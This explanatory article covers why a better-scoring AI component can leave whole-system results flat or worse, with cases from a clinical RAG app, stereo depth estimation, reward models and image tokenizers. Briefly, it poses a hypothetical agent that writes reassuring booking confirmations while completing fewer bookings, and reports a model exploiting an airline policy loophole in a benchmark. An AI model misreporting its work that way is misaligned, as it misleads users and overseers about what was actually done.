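# When a better part makes an AI system worse: component scores and whole-system results

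## Parts, whole systems and how each is scored

Most AI systems in use consist of several parts, which engineers tend to test and replace one at a time. A part can do better on its own test while the whole system does no better, or even worse. MAM-AI, a research prototype, answers clinical questions from nurses and midwives in Zanzibar by finding passages in medical guidelines and giving them to a small language model on an Android device. In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) replaced the part that finds the passages with a better one. On test cases from Kenya, the share of relevant passages among those found rose by nearly half, but the answers contained no more of the facts they should have included.

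### Systems as boxes and arrows

A *system* is everything that turns an input into the result somebody wants. A *part* is any piece of the system that one could replace with another doing the same job. Not every part is an AI model. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes models, which predict, classify or generate; algorithms, which route requests and check or combine outputs by fixed rules; and tools, such as databases, search indexes and code execution. Control logic connects these pieces and selects which one handles a given input and what context it receives. Control logic also counts as a part, since someone can rewrite it.

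The easiest way to picture a system is to draw a box for each part, and an arrow wherever one part's output becomes another part's input. For MAM-AI the drawing is a single line:

question → retriever → guideline passages → language model → answer

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the same picture as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which no path of arrows leads back to its start. Its running example comes from self-driving cars, where one model estimates how far away things are and a second model uses those estimates to detect pedestrians. In this pair, the depth estimator is *upstream* and the pedestrian detector is *downstream*.

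In conventional software, engineers can improve a well-designed module without changing the others, because a specification fixes what each module must do. Learned models rarely have such a specification. A pedestrian detector may have adapted to the particular mistakes of the depth estimator whose output it was trained on, so a new estimator that makes fewer but different mistakes can make the detector less accurate. This dependence, where changing one part changes how well another works, is called *entanglement*. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a better upstream model often helps the models downstream, but their breakdown of the downstream model's error shows several ways the benefit can be lost.

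### The parts that recur

A *retriever* searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, and a language model reads them and writes the answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and they call the model that writes the answer the generator. MAM-AI's retriever turns the question into a list of numbers, compares it with lists computed in advance for 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents, and puts the three closest passages into the prompt, the text that the generator reads. The generator can draw on those three passages and what it learned in training.

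A *reward model* gives an answer a numerical score that estimates how people would judge it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human judgements about which answers are better and train the reward model on them. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to favour the kind of answer that scored well. In this last step, the language model being trained is called the *policy*, viewed as a probability distribution over the outputs it might give to a prompt.

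The same reward model can also be used without training the language model any further. In *best-of-N sampling*, the language model writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

A *verifier* marks an answer right or wrong, and it can replace the reward model wherever there is something definite to check. In Lambert's example, the task is to find the sum of all primes below 20, and a few lines of code extract the final answer, compare it with 77 and return a 1 or a 0. For a computer program, the verifier can be a set of unit tests. A request to explain opportunity cost has no answer key, so a learned judge still has to score the response for clarity and completeness. Some verifiers are fixed rules and others are language models. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the move towards language-model verifiers to the difficulty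 fixed rules have with answers in an unexpected format.

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, taking actions along the way. At any step it may issue a *tool call*, a structured request to do something such as search a flight database or run a test file. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before its next step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this software the *harness* and says that evaluating "an agent" always means evaluating the harness and the model together.

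Agents don't quite fit the diagram, because the arrow from the tool leads back to the model. Drawing a new box for every step fixes this but makes the chain very long. The long chain shows why an early mistake by an agent does more harm than a late one, since more steps come after it.

### Component score and system score

A *component score* measures one part on its own test set. A *system score* measures what the whole system delivers, such as correct answers, completed tasks or safe journeys.

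Ren's evaluation of MAM-AI includes scores for two components and for the whole system. Ren tested the retriever on 3,185 clinical queries, with guideline passages graded from 0 to 6 for relevance. The generator was tested on 2,989 questions with passages known to be good, so that any claim the passages did not support came from the generator. For the system score, Ren ran the complete app on 312 clinical cases written by nurses in Kenya and counted how many of the key facts in an expert's answer appeared in the app's reply.

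The inputs to a downstream part depend on what is upstream, as Wu and colleagues note, so they can change even while the part's test set stays fixed for years. A score for a downstream part therefore means little unless one knows what inputs it received. Supplying good passages by hand makes scores comparable from one version to the next, but it tests the part under conditions that will seldom occur in use.

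Reward models and verifiers raise a different difficulty because they are mainly used during training and may not be part of the finished product. Their system score is then the performance of the policy they helped train. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, describes methods that define a verifier's quality this way, by retraining the policy and measuring the result. This takes far more resources than counting how often the verifier agrees with a person.

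The system score is the one that matters to users, but it is a poor guide to repairs. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, points out that an end-to-end run can take hours and still not show which part caused a failure. A team therefore needs component scores to find faults, but problems arise when it also uses them to decide whether to adopt a replacement.

### Reversal, no transfer and tracking

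Once both scores are on the table, three patterns are worth a name.

| Outcome | Component score | System score |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | rises with the change | falls, in the same comparison |
| No transfer | rises with the change | stays where it was, within error |
| Tracking | rises and falls across the versions compared | rises and falls with it |

Wu and colleagues use "self-defeating improvement" for a reversal in which the downstream model still does worse after engineers have retrained it to suit the new upstream part. Many teams that swap a retriever cannot retrain the language model behind it, because another company owns the model. These teams need to know about the drop that occurs without retraining, so "reversal" here covers drops with or without it.

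The definition of no transfer depends on the words "within error". Ren ran the same configuration of MAM-AI in two experiments and got key-fact scores of 0.139 and 0.126. The new retriever changed the score by 0.001, which is indistinguishable from no change when the same configuration can vary by 0.013. A change of 0.01 would have been indistinguishable too. A finding of no transfer is therefore only as good as the test's power to detect a gain, because a small or noisy test will produce that finding for almost any replacement.

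Reversal and no transfer describe the replacement of one part with another, while tracking describes a whole collection of versions. Researchers usually express tracking as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. People often treat a fact about one replacement as a fact about the whole collection, or the reverse, and both are mistakes.

A weak or negative correlation between component scores and system scores doesn't show whether a particular change of component will help. Suppose vendor P sells two versions of a retriever with component scores of 60 and 70, and the systems built on them score 50 and 55. Vendor Q's two versions score 80 and 90, but they suit this particular system less well, and the system scores are 40 and 45. The correlation across the four versions is −0.6, yet each vendor's upgrade raises the system score by five points. A customer of P gains by installing P's new version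 but loses by switching to Q for its higher component scores. A correlation near zero is even weaker evidence that better components make systems worse, since it is also what we would expect if the choice of version had no effect on the system and the system scores differed only by noise.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models of the time, scores on the benchmark RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of training with those models. This is a good reason to distrust RewardBench for ranking the top models, but it does not identify any single upgrade that made a policy worse. The comparison is also limited to top models, and when models' scores are close together, small chance differences determine their ranking.

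A strong correlation between part and system scores doesn't guarantee that a particular upgrade will help, either. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on a successor to that benchmark, then used each model for best-of-N sampling with 16 answers per prompt. The correlation between the two results was 0.87. If both scores follow a bell curve, that correlation still leaves about one in six randomly drawn pairs of models in opposite order on the two measures. Disagreement is more likely when two models have similar benchmark scores, as an old part and its proposed replacement often do. Some of these disagreements would be measurement noise and others true reversals, and only a direct comparison of the two parts in the system can distinguish them.

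Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train policies, and there the pattern changed. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. When the reward model and the policy started from different trained models, results dropped sharply, even for some of the benchmark's top scorers. This happened when reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct were used to train a policy from the Tulu 3 family, although both descend from the same base model. The same benchmark score therefore tracked results in one system but largely failed to in another, so whether a benchmark can be trusted also depends on the system. Component scores can still predict the results of reinforcement learning in some cases. For verifiers of mathematical and scientific reasoning, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on their benchmark predicted the gains from training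 very closely, with an R² (the square of the correlation) above 0.92.

### Where the system ends

Whoever evaluates a system has to choose where it ends, because a diagram of its parts doesn't settle that. The end could be the model's output, the completed task, or the effect on the person who wanted the task done. Whether a replacement part counts as an improvement can depend on this choice.

Anthropic's guide distinguishes an agent's transcript, the full record of what it wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world when it finished. For example, a transcript may end with a message that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. If a new model wrote clearer and more reassuring confirmations but completed fewer bookings, it would score higher than the old model on a test based only on the messages and lower on one based on the database.

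Widening the boundary of what is scored can also turn a failure into a success. On a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the earlier Anthropic model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the task as written, but Anthropic says it found the customer a better solution, though a real airline might have judged the result differently.

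Even with the boundary fixed, a system can have more than one score that matters. Ren compared two generators of the same size for MAM-AI under the same prompt. Gemma 3n conveyed more of the key facts than Gemma 4, 0.351 against 0.279, and also did better on a set of questions with marking schemes written by physicians. But an automated judge flagged 11 of Gemma 3n's 312 answers as dangerous to a patient if followed, against one of Gemma 4's. A second AI model checked the flags, upholding about ten of the 11 and dismissing the one against Gemma 4. No clinician has reviewed them yet. Ren chose Gemma 4, which would look like a step backwards to anyone who considered only the key facts score.

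All of these scores measure only the text of the answer. Ren had planned a field test in Zanzibar, but it could not go ahead, so there are no data on what either the better retriever or the safer generator would change for a nurse treating a patient.

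## Why parts are tested separately

People who build language software have known for decades that a good part doesn't guarantee a good system. In *Evaluating natural language processing systems*, Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993) reviewed how the field tested its programs and concluded that the methods took too little account of the programs' tasks and settings. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) gathered 257 papers, published between 1981 and 2024, that raise concerns about evaluation in language processing and machine learning. Developers still test parts separately, and they have some good reasons, such as finding faults. But those reasons may not justify using component scores to choose between versions.

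### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

The usual names for the two ways of testing come from natural language processing. In *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (1994), the computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones contrasted *intrinsic* evaluation, which measures a system against its own design objectives, with *extrinsic* evaluation, which measures how well it serves an outside purpose. A translation program that fully analyzes the grammar of every sentence might do well on intrinsic evaluation but badly on extrinsic evaluation because its translations confuse readers.

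Resnik and Lin (2010), in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, apply the distinction to one part of a hypothetical search engine, an analyser that reduces sentences to triples such as "Thomas Edison, patented, bulbs". The triples let a question about Edison's patent match a document worded differently. An intrinsic test compares the triples with an answer key and produces a component score. An extrinsic test runs the search engine with one analyser, then with another, and compares the search results. This is a *swap test*, in which the whole system runs twice on the same tasks with only one part changed.

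Resnik and Lin recommend testing both the parts and the whole, because parts interact in ways that are hard to foresee. Errors can multiply along a chain. If four parts are each right 95% of the time, and any one error spoils the result, the system is right only about 81% of the time. Errors can also cancel out. Resnik and Lin describe systems for cross-language search, where the query and the documents are in different languages. The translation part of these systems did little better than word-for-word translation, but the searches worked about as well as searches within one language, because queries and documents express the same idea in several words and some of them survive bad translation.

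Sparck Jones saw a trade-off between testing a whole system and testing its parts. Testing the whole system leaves the least doubt about whether the test is the right one, but it reveals the least about how the system works. Testing a part reveals the most, but it may hold the part to a standard that doesn't matter in use.

### Cost

To show what an extrinsic test involves, Sparck Jones imagined a program that teaches architecture students to design houses and answers their questions in English. To find out whether typing in English serves students better than choosing from menus, someone would have to build an equivalent menu interface, train substitute students to the right level, find judges to rate the finished house plans, and collect questionnaires. She called the procedure "elaborate and expensive", and it would still compare the two interfaces under only one set of conditions.

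Tests of AI agents don't need the substitute students, but they are expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent roughly $40,000 on nine benchmarks. That paid for only one run of each configuration, which is too few to measure how much a score varies by chance. The median cost of testing one agent on eight of the benchmarks was about $800, and a single run on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, could cost as much as $2,829. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software problems with images, cost more than $2,200.

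Testing a component costs far less than testing the whole system. One common test of an agent's model supplies the correct record of a task so far and compares the model's next step with a reference. It takes one call to the model per step, and every model gets the same input. A reward-model benchmark likewise requires no full training run, since the reward model only has to score existing answers. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimated prices for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tasks on four agent benchmarks cost between $0.38 and $1.89 each, while on 16 of 19 simpler benchmarks an item cost less than two cents.

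At those prices, a team can afford to run component tests after every change to find faults. Choosing a version by its component score is justified only if the cheap test predicts the result of the expensive one well enough. Song and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that it can. They took 14 language models with known scores on the four agent benchmarks and looked for 100 items in the simpler benchmarks whose results best predicted those scores. To check the method, they predicted each model's score after choosing the items and fitting the prediction using only the other 13. The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average. The method also predicted which of two models would do better as an agent 84% of the time, at less than a hundredth of the cost of the full tests.

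This result strongly supports using the prediction to narrow down a long list of models, but it is weaker support for a final choice between two. The prediction depends on full agent tests of the other 13 models, all run in the same harness, and Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for new models unlike those. The 84% also covers every pair among the 14 models, including pairs much further apart, and so easier to order, than an old model and its replacement tend to be.

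SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix bugs described in text, yet many of the items that best predicted its scores were visual puzzles. Most of the models could already do the simpler coding items, so those items no longer separated strong models from weak ones. The puzzles still did, presumably because they reflect some more general ability. A developer who trained a model on visual puzzles could therefore raise its predicted score without making it any better at fixing bugs.

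Cheap component tests can also miss a failure altogether. *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (2026) reports a case in which further training clearly improved models' next steps, but none of the models completed a workflow that required tools. Component tests are cheap enough to justify using them to discard weak candidates, but the last two or three still need a swap test. The swap test doesn't have to use every task. Ndzomga found that keeping only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had solved cut the number of tasks by 44–70% and largely preserved the ranking of agents.

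Tests with real users are even more expensive, and rarer. *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a survey of systems that generate text, finds very little research on how such systems change results in actual use. It cites a study in which language models responded well to health queries when given the scenario directly or tested with a simulated user, but much worse with real people, who often explained themselves confusingly. The survey expresses hope for many more tests of real-world impact by 2036, but predicts that most evaluations will still be simpler and cheaper.

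### Combinations

Suppose a system has four parts, each with three versions. Testing each version on its own takes 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 component tests, while testing every combination takes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 whole-system tests. With six parts, the numbers are 18 and 729. Ndzomga gives a median cost of $163 for one agent's run on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. At that price, the 81 tests would cost about $13,000, without any repeats to measure noise. Sparck Jones wanted evaluators to vary the conditions of use as well as the parts, which multiplies the number of runs again. She noted that long projects in information retrieval had carried out thousands of runs.

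The 12 component tests can replace the 81 whole-system tests only if the best system consists of the best version of each part. That would be true if each part helped by the same amount whatever the others were, but because of entanglement, it often isn't. Component tests that are reliable enough to rule out the worst version of each part can still reduce the number of combinations to test from 81 to 16.

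The argument also applies mainly to people designing a system from scratch. Someone replacing one part of a working system only has to compare the old system with the new one. Even trying every alternative for all four parts, one at a time, takes only nine whole-system tests, one for the existing system and two for each part. This will miss two new versions that work well only with each other, but it shows whether each replacement helps the existing system. So the number of combinations is a reason to shortlist versions by component score when building a new system, but it is not much of a reason to judge a single replacement that way, and it has no bearing on finding faults.

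### Finding the faulty part

Component scores are most useful when the system score has fallen and nobody knows which part caused the drop, or whether any did, since users' questions may have changed. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) points out that a system can retrieve the correct passage and still give a wrong answer because the generator misreads it. A count of wrong answers alone would not distinguish this from a failed search. If the retriever still finds the right passages on its own test set but the generator has become worse at reading good ones, the team can start with the generator.

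Separate tests also allow experiments that would be impossible in the finished product. Resnik and Lin describe a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence using labels that mark each word as a noun, verb and so on. An evaluator can start with hand-corrected labels, much as Ren gave MAM-AI's generator good passages, then add mistakes, a few more each time, to see how quickly the parser gets worse. The result shows how much the system would gain from a better labeller, or whether the labeller is already good enough.

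These tests can miss a fault in the match between two entangled parts, because both parts may pass their own tests and still fail together. The tests also don't determine which replacement to choose for a weak part. Knowing that the retriever is the weakest part is a good reason to look for another one, but it isn't enough to tell which of the available retrievers would suit this generator.

### A common yardstick

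The maker of a part used by thousands of customers cannot test it in every customer's product, and customers cannot compare parts whose makers each chose a different test. A shared benchmark solves both problems, but its tasks must not be specific to any one product. The standard benchmark for embedding models, which turn text into the lists of numbers that many retrievers compare, is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, explains that MTEB fixes the datasets, task types and measures so that models' scores can be compared directly. It has become the leaderboard that developers cite when they release a new embedding model. Researchers also divide the subject by part. *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?* (2025) reviewed 63 papers on testing retrieval-augmented generation and sorted them by whether they evaluated retrievers,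 generators or embeddings.

Shared tests may also speed up progress. From the late 1980s, the US defence research agency ran regular evaluations in which research groups tried their systems on the same language tasks. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, records the claim that these programmes significantly raised performance and encouraged useful engineering, but adds that they rested on very strong assumptions. One assumption, which she had named in 1994, was that a system's relative score correctly predicts how useful it will be in operation.

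That assumption is doubtful even within MTEB. Baidya found no embedding model that was best at every type of task. Models trained to recognise sentences with similar meanings did well on similarity tests but poorly at retrieval, because a question and its answer may be worded very differently. A customer who needs a retriever should therefore ignore the overall ranking and look at the retrieval scores, though even those were measured on other people's documents. Sparck Jones concluded that intrinsic tests are of limited value for general-purpose parts, which need extrinsic tests in a variety of settings. A public leaderboard is a sensible place to find versions to try, but it is little help in finding faults because it does not contain the inputs on which a particular system fails.

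### Separate owners

Large systems rarely have a single owner. Wu and colleagues list the practical obstacles to treating such a system as one model. A cloud provider may own some parts, which its customers cannot alter. Other parts may run on incompatible software or learn from data held in different data centres. A personalisation model may need retraining every few hours, which would be impractical for a large language model. Hundreds or even thousands of downstream models may depend on one upstream model.

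Wu and colleagues offer this list to explain why engineers train the parts separately, but most of these reasons don't prevent engineers from testing the parts together. A company that cannot retrain a cloud provider's model can still run its own system with the old version and then with the new one. The number of downstream uses, however, does make testing harder. A team whose model feeds 300 products may have no access to most of them. If a new version helped 290 and harmed ten, the team would also have to decide how much the ten mattered. A component score avoids that decision only because it doesn't count the harm to those ten products.

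For the upstream team, then, a component score is a reasonable test of whether a new version is fit to offer to others. It also helps teams find faults, since each team can check its own part without waiting for the rest. The owner of a downstream product, however, can run the whole system and has to deal with the results.

### Papers and product launches

Component scores also benefit the people who publish them, which helps explain why component testing persists but does not justify using the scores for either purpose. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about language model leaderboards. All three who worked on language processing said peer reviewers expect a comparison with the best current models. Those in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. All eight distrusted the rankings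 but still used them as a rough guide, which one described as a way "to somehow limit my search space".

Eight interviews, mostly with PhD students, cannot establish how common this is. Some of the answers also suggest that leaderboards have less influence than their critics fear. Seven of the eight interviewees chose models mainly because colleagues and other people they trusted recommended them, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand.

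Companies have more money at stake. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) mentions reports that some spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach top scores on benchmarks such as ARC-AGI. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes benchmarks as an important marketing tool and attributes their survival partly to the lack of a better alternative. One of its examples is Llama 4, a model family Meta released in 2025. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

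Sadeghi and colleagues report that, for the same launch, Meta tested many private variants on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The model it submitted for ranking differed substantially from the one it released to the public, so anyone who chose Llama 4 because of that ranking was relying on the score of a model they could not install.

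## How a better part can make the whole worse

A component score can mislead even when nobody has inflated it, because a part that really makes fewer errors can still harm the system. Wu and colleagues give the most general account of how this happens. Their account covers the hardest case to explain, the self-defeating improvement, where the harm remains after retraining.

They measure each model by its *loss*, a number that rises with the model's errors on a fixed test set. A replacement counts as self-defeating only if the new upstream model has a lower loss than the old one and at least one downstream model has a higher loss than before, even after engineers retrain that downstream model with the same learning algorithm.

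Because this definition requires harm to only "at least one" downstream model, it can include replacements that improve the system as a whole. For example, a new depth estimator that harms a self-driving car's pedestrian detector but helps its car detector counts as self-defeating, even if the car drives more safely overall. The definition also covers only retraining done the same way as before. With a larger downstream model or different training data, the same replacement might improve the results.

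### Three sources of error

Suppose the downstream model detects pedestrians with the help of a depth estimator, and its loss is the percentage of pedestrians it misses. Wu and colleagues' analysis compares four values of that loss:

- *a* is the lowest loss that any detector could reach with the best possible use of the original images.
- *b* is the lowest loss that any detector could reach using this depth estimator's output.
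- *c* is the lowest loss that a detector of the chosen design could reach using that output.
- *d* is the loss of the detector that the engineers actually trained.

The gap between the actual detector and the ideal one then splits into three terms:

*d* − *a* = (*b* − *a*) + (*c* − *b*) + (*d* − *c*)

*b* − *a* is the *upstream error*, *c* − *b* is the *downstream approximation error*, and *d* − *c* is the *downstream estimation error*. Suppose *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are 2%, 6%, 8% and 10%. A new depth estimator lowers *b* to 5%, so its output is potentially more useful. But the output is also harder for the detector to use, so *c* rises to 9% and *d* to 12%. The detector now misses 12% of pedestrians instead of 10%, although the upstream error has fallen.

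The equation can help engineers diagnose a reversal, but it cannot predict when one will happen because it is true by simple arithmetic. Replacing a part leaves *a* unchanged, so if *d* rises, at least one of the three terms must have risen, and each needs a different repair. Only *d* is easy to measure, so engineers have to infer the rest by changing the downstream model or its training and seeing what happens.

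The upstream error grows when the new part's output contains less of what the downstream task needs. One cause is *loss mismatch*, where the upstream and downstream tests penalise different errors. Another is *distribution mismatch*, where the upstream test concentrates on inputs that matter little downstream. Wu and colleagues imagine an image model that learns to tell cats from dogs and passes its internal description of each picture to a second model, which identifies dog breeds. The image model could get better at its own task by giving all dogs nearly the same description, but the second model would then be unable to tell a beagle from a boxer, and retraining it would not recover the lost detail. They also cite real training techniques that raised networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but made the networks less useful as a basis for other recognition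 tasks.

The approximation error grows when the downstream model is too simple to use the improvement. For example, suppose a bakery system predicts whether dough will rise from a thermometer reading, but can use only one cut-off and predicts a rise for any reading above it. Three batches are at 5, 25 and 60 degrees, and only the batch at 25 will rise. The old thermometer reads the two cooler batches correctly but shows 0 for the hottest, so a cut-off at 15 gives the right answer for all three. A new thermometer reads every batch correctly, but no single cut-off can then get more than two right. A predictor with both a lower and an upper limit would get all three right again.

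The estimation error grows when a good downstream model exists but training doesn't find it. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that must draw a curve between two groups of points from only six labelled examples. With the old upstream model, a simple curve works well and six examples are enough to find it. The better upstream model makes the ideal curve more complicated, and training on six examples produces a worse one. More data might turn this loss into a gain, so a team that tests a new part with too little retraining may wrongly reject it.

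### A depth estimator that harmed detection

Wu and colleagues tested these ideas on a system that finds cars and pedestrians using two cameras side by side. The nearer an object is, the more its position shifts between the two pictures. The upstream model estimates this shift, called the *disparity*, for every pixel. A fixed formula converts the disparities into distances, and a further step turns the distances into a three-dimensional cloud of points. The detectors then use the cloud and the pictures to look for cars and pedestrians.

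The old and new depth estimators had the same design, but Wu and colleagues trained the old one to minimise errors in distance and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. The component test also measured disparity, which gave the new estimator an advantage. Its average error was 1.21, compared with 1.28 for the old one.

They then trained two designs of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each estimator's output. The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a detector finds most of the objects with few false alarms. These are the scores for locating objects in three dimensions, with a last column for detectors that received the correct disparities:

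| Detector | Old estimator | New estimator | Correct disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the drop for cars to upstream error. Distance is inversely proportional to disparity, so the same disparity error causes a much larger distance error for distant objects. Suppose the distance in metres is 400 divided by the disparity in pixels. An object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, so an estimate one pixel too low places it 26 centimetres too far away. An object 40 metres away has a disparity of 10 pixels, and the same one-pixel error places it 4.4 metres too far away. Training on distance errors therefore penalized the old estimator more for disparity errors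 on distant objects, while the new estimator's training did not include this extra penalty.

The disparity errors at different distances fit this explanation. Within 20 metres, the new estimator's error was 1.21, compared with 1.32 for the old one. Beyond 20 metres, the new estimator was worse, at 1.20 compared with about 1.11. Points within 20 metres made up roughly four-fifths of the test, judging by the old estimator's overall average of 1.28, but most cars were relatively far away. The old estimator would probably have done better on a test of distance errors, just as the car detectors did better with it. For cars, the problem was largely a badly chosen component test, and reporting near and far errors separately would have revealed it.

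That explanation doesn't work for pedestrians, because the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the new estimator was better. Point-RCNN still scored almost seven points lower with it. The detectors had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and the new estimator produced noisier point clouds for the distant ones. Wu and colleagues suspected that this noise made it harder to learn the shape of a pedestrian, so they retrained the detectors without pedestrians beyond 20 metres. Both detectors then scored higher with the new estimator than with the old one, Point-RCNN by 34.20 to 30.53 and Frustum PointNet by 46.14 to 44.10. This is good evidence that the new estimator's output was more useful for nearby pedestrians and that the original training had failed to exploit it.

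For Point-RCNN, though, this only recovered the earlier loss. Its score of 34.20 is about the same as the 34.42 it had reached with the old estimator and the full training data, so a team using that detector would have gained nothing by changing both the estimator and the training data. A team using Frustum PointNet would have gained about two points over its best result with the old estimator.

The evidence for a reversal is also uneven. Frustum PointNet's pedestrian score hardly changed in the first experiment, although it fell from 50.49 to 48.29 on a version of the test that used a view from above. The car detectors lost only about a point each, and the published tables give no margin of error, so chance may account for some of those losses. Chance is less likely to explain Point-RCNN's loss of almost seven points on pedestrians.

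The experiment dates from 2021 and used detectors that were already a few years old, so the scores are of historical interest only. The last column of the table shows that a large enough improvement in depth estimation would have raised every detector's score by at least 19 points. The reversal came from a change of about 5% in the average error, which combined gains at some distances with losses at others.

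### Sharper copies, worse pictures

Image generators are a more recent example with a larger effect. Many of them combine two models. The first, a *tokenizer*, compresses a picture into a grid with a short list of numbers at each position, and can turn a grid back into a picture. The second, the generator, learns to produce new grids, which the tokenizer turns into new pictures. Developers can test a tokenizer on its own by compressing real pictures, restoring them and comparing the results with the originals.

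In *Reconstruction vs. Generation* (2025), Yao, Yang and Wang compared tokenizers that store 16, 32 or 64 numbers at each position, and trained new generators for each. They scored both restored and generated pictures by Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of a set of pictures are from those of real ones, so lower scores are better.

| Numbers per position | Restored pictures | Generated pictures, smaller generator | Generated pictures, larger generator |
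|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.43 | 21.20 | 8.80 |
| 32 | 0.24 | 31.90 | 11.20 |
| 64 | 0.18 | 45.81 | 16.51 |

Storing more numbers preserves more detail, but it gives the generator more to learn in the same amount of training. This looks like a mixture of approximation and estimation error. From the first row to the last, the larger generator's score worsened by 7.7 points and the smaller one's by 24.6. Size seems to help, but only partly, since the larger generator's error still nearly doubled. Yao and colleagues note that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 got better pictures from longer lists, but only with a much larger model that cost far more to train.

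The reversal depends on how developers train the tokenizer as well as on the length of the lists. Yao and colleagues trained another 32-number tokenizer to produce grids that resembled the internal descriptions of an existing vision model. It scored 0.33 on restored pictures, and the smaller generator scored 19.93 with it. Both results beat those of the ordinary 16-number tokenizer, so the reversal between 16 and 32 numbers was avoidable. With 64 numbers, the same method improved the restoration score to 0.23 but worsened the generator's score to 29.86. *RecTok* (2026) describes another training method, with which longer lists consistently led to better generated pictures.

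Another possible cause is that the test of restored pictures is too easy. It gives the tokenizer's decoder, the half that turns grids into pictures, grids made from real pictures, whereas in use the decoder receives slightly inaccurate grids from the generator. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) examines tokenizers built on a fixed vision model and argues that the generator's errors are about equally large in every direction, while the decoder is much more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others. Such a decoder can restore real pictures very well and still spoil generated ones. Replacing the tokenizer therefore changes both the grids the generator learns from and the decoder that turns its output into pictures.

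Training the tokenizer and generator together, an obvious remedy, can also cause problems. Shutkin, Parkhomenko and colleagues (2026), in *KVAE*, describe earlier experiments in which the generator's training error also adjusted the tokenizer directly. This pushed the tokenizer towards simpler grids that were easier for the generator to learn but led to worse pictures. Shutkin and colleagues conclude that scores for restored pictures don't reliably predict the quality of generated ones. The two can still improve together. One of their own video tokenizers stores 64 numbers per position, compared with a rival's 32, and beat that rival on both restored video and generated images.

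### Two parts whose errors fit together

When two upstream parts feed the same downstream part, a further kind of error can cause a reversal, even when every part has the same task and every test uses the same cases. For example, in a set of ten cases, 1 to 5 are positive and 6 to 10 are negative. Parts *u* and *v* each label every case, and a combiner gives the final answer using only their two labels.

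| Cases | Truth | Part *v* | Old *u* | New *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| 4 | positive | negative | negative | positive |
| 5 | positive | negative | negative | negative |
| 6 | negative | positive | negative | positive |
| 7 | negative | positive | negative | negative |
| 8, 9, 10 | negative | negative | positive | negative |

The old *u* is right in five cases out of ten, no better than chance, and *v* is right in six. But their labels match on every positive case and differ on every negative one, so a combiner that outputs "positive" when the labels match and "negative" when they differ is right in all ten cases.

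The new *u* is right in eight cases. But both parts now output "positive" on cases 1, 2, 3 and 6, so the combiner has to give all four the same answer and gets at least one wrong. Both output "negative" on cases 5, 8, 9 and 10, so it gets at least one of those wrong too. The best retrained combiner is therefore right in only eight cases. It could do equally well by copying the new *u* and ignoring *v*, because *v* is also wrong in both cases the new *u* gets wrong and so can't help correct them.

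Wu and colleagues call this *upstream compatibility error*. Let *b*′ be the lowest loss that any combiner could reach if *v* gave way to the ideal partner for *u*. The upstream error then splits in two:

*b* − *a* = (*b* − *b*′) + (*b*′ − *a*)

The compatibility error is *b* − *b*′, the extra loss from using *v* instead of the ideal partner. With the old *u* it is zero, since the combiner already makes no mistakes. The ideal partner for the new *u* would output "positive" only on cases 5 and 6, and the combiner could then flip the new *u*'s output in those two cases. The loss would be zero with that partner but is 20% with *v*, so the compatibility error is 20 percentage points and accounts for the entire reversal. The ideal partner would be right in only five cases, one fewer than *v*, so anyone choosing by component score would choose *v* instead.

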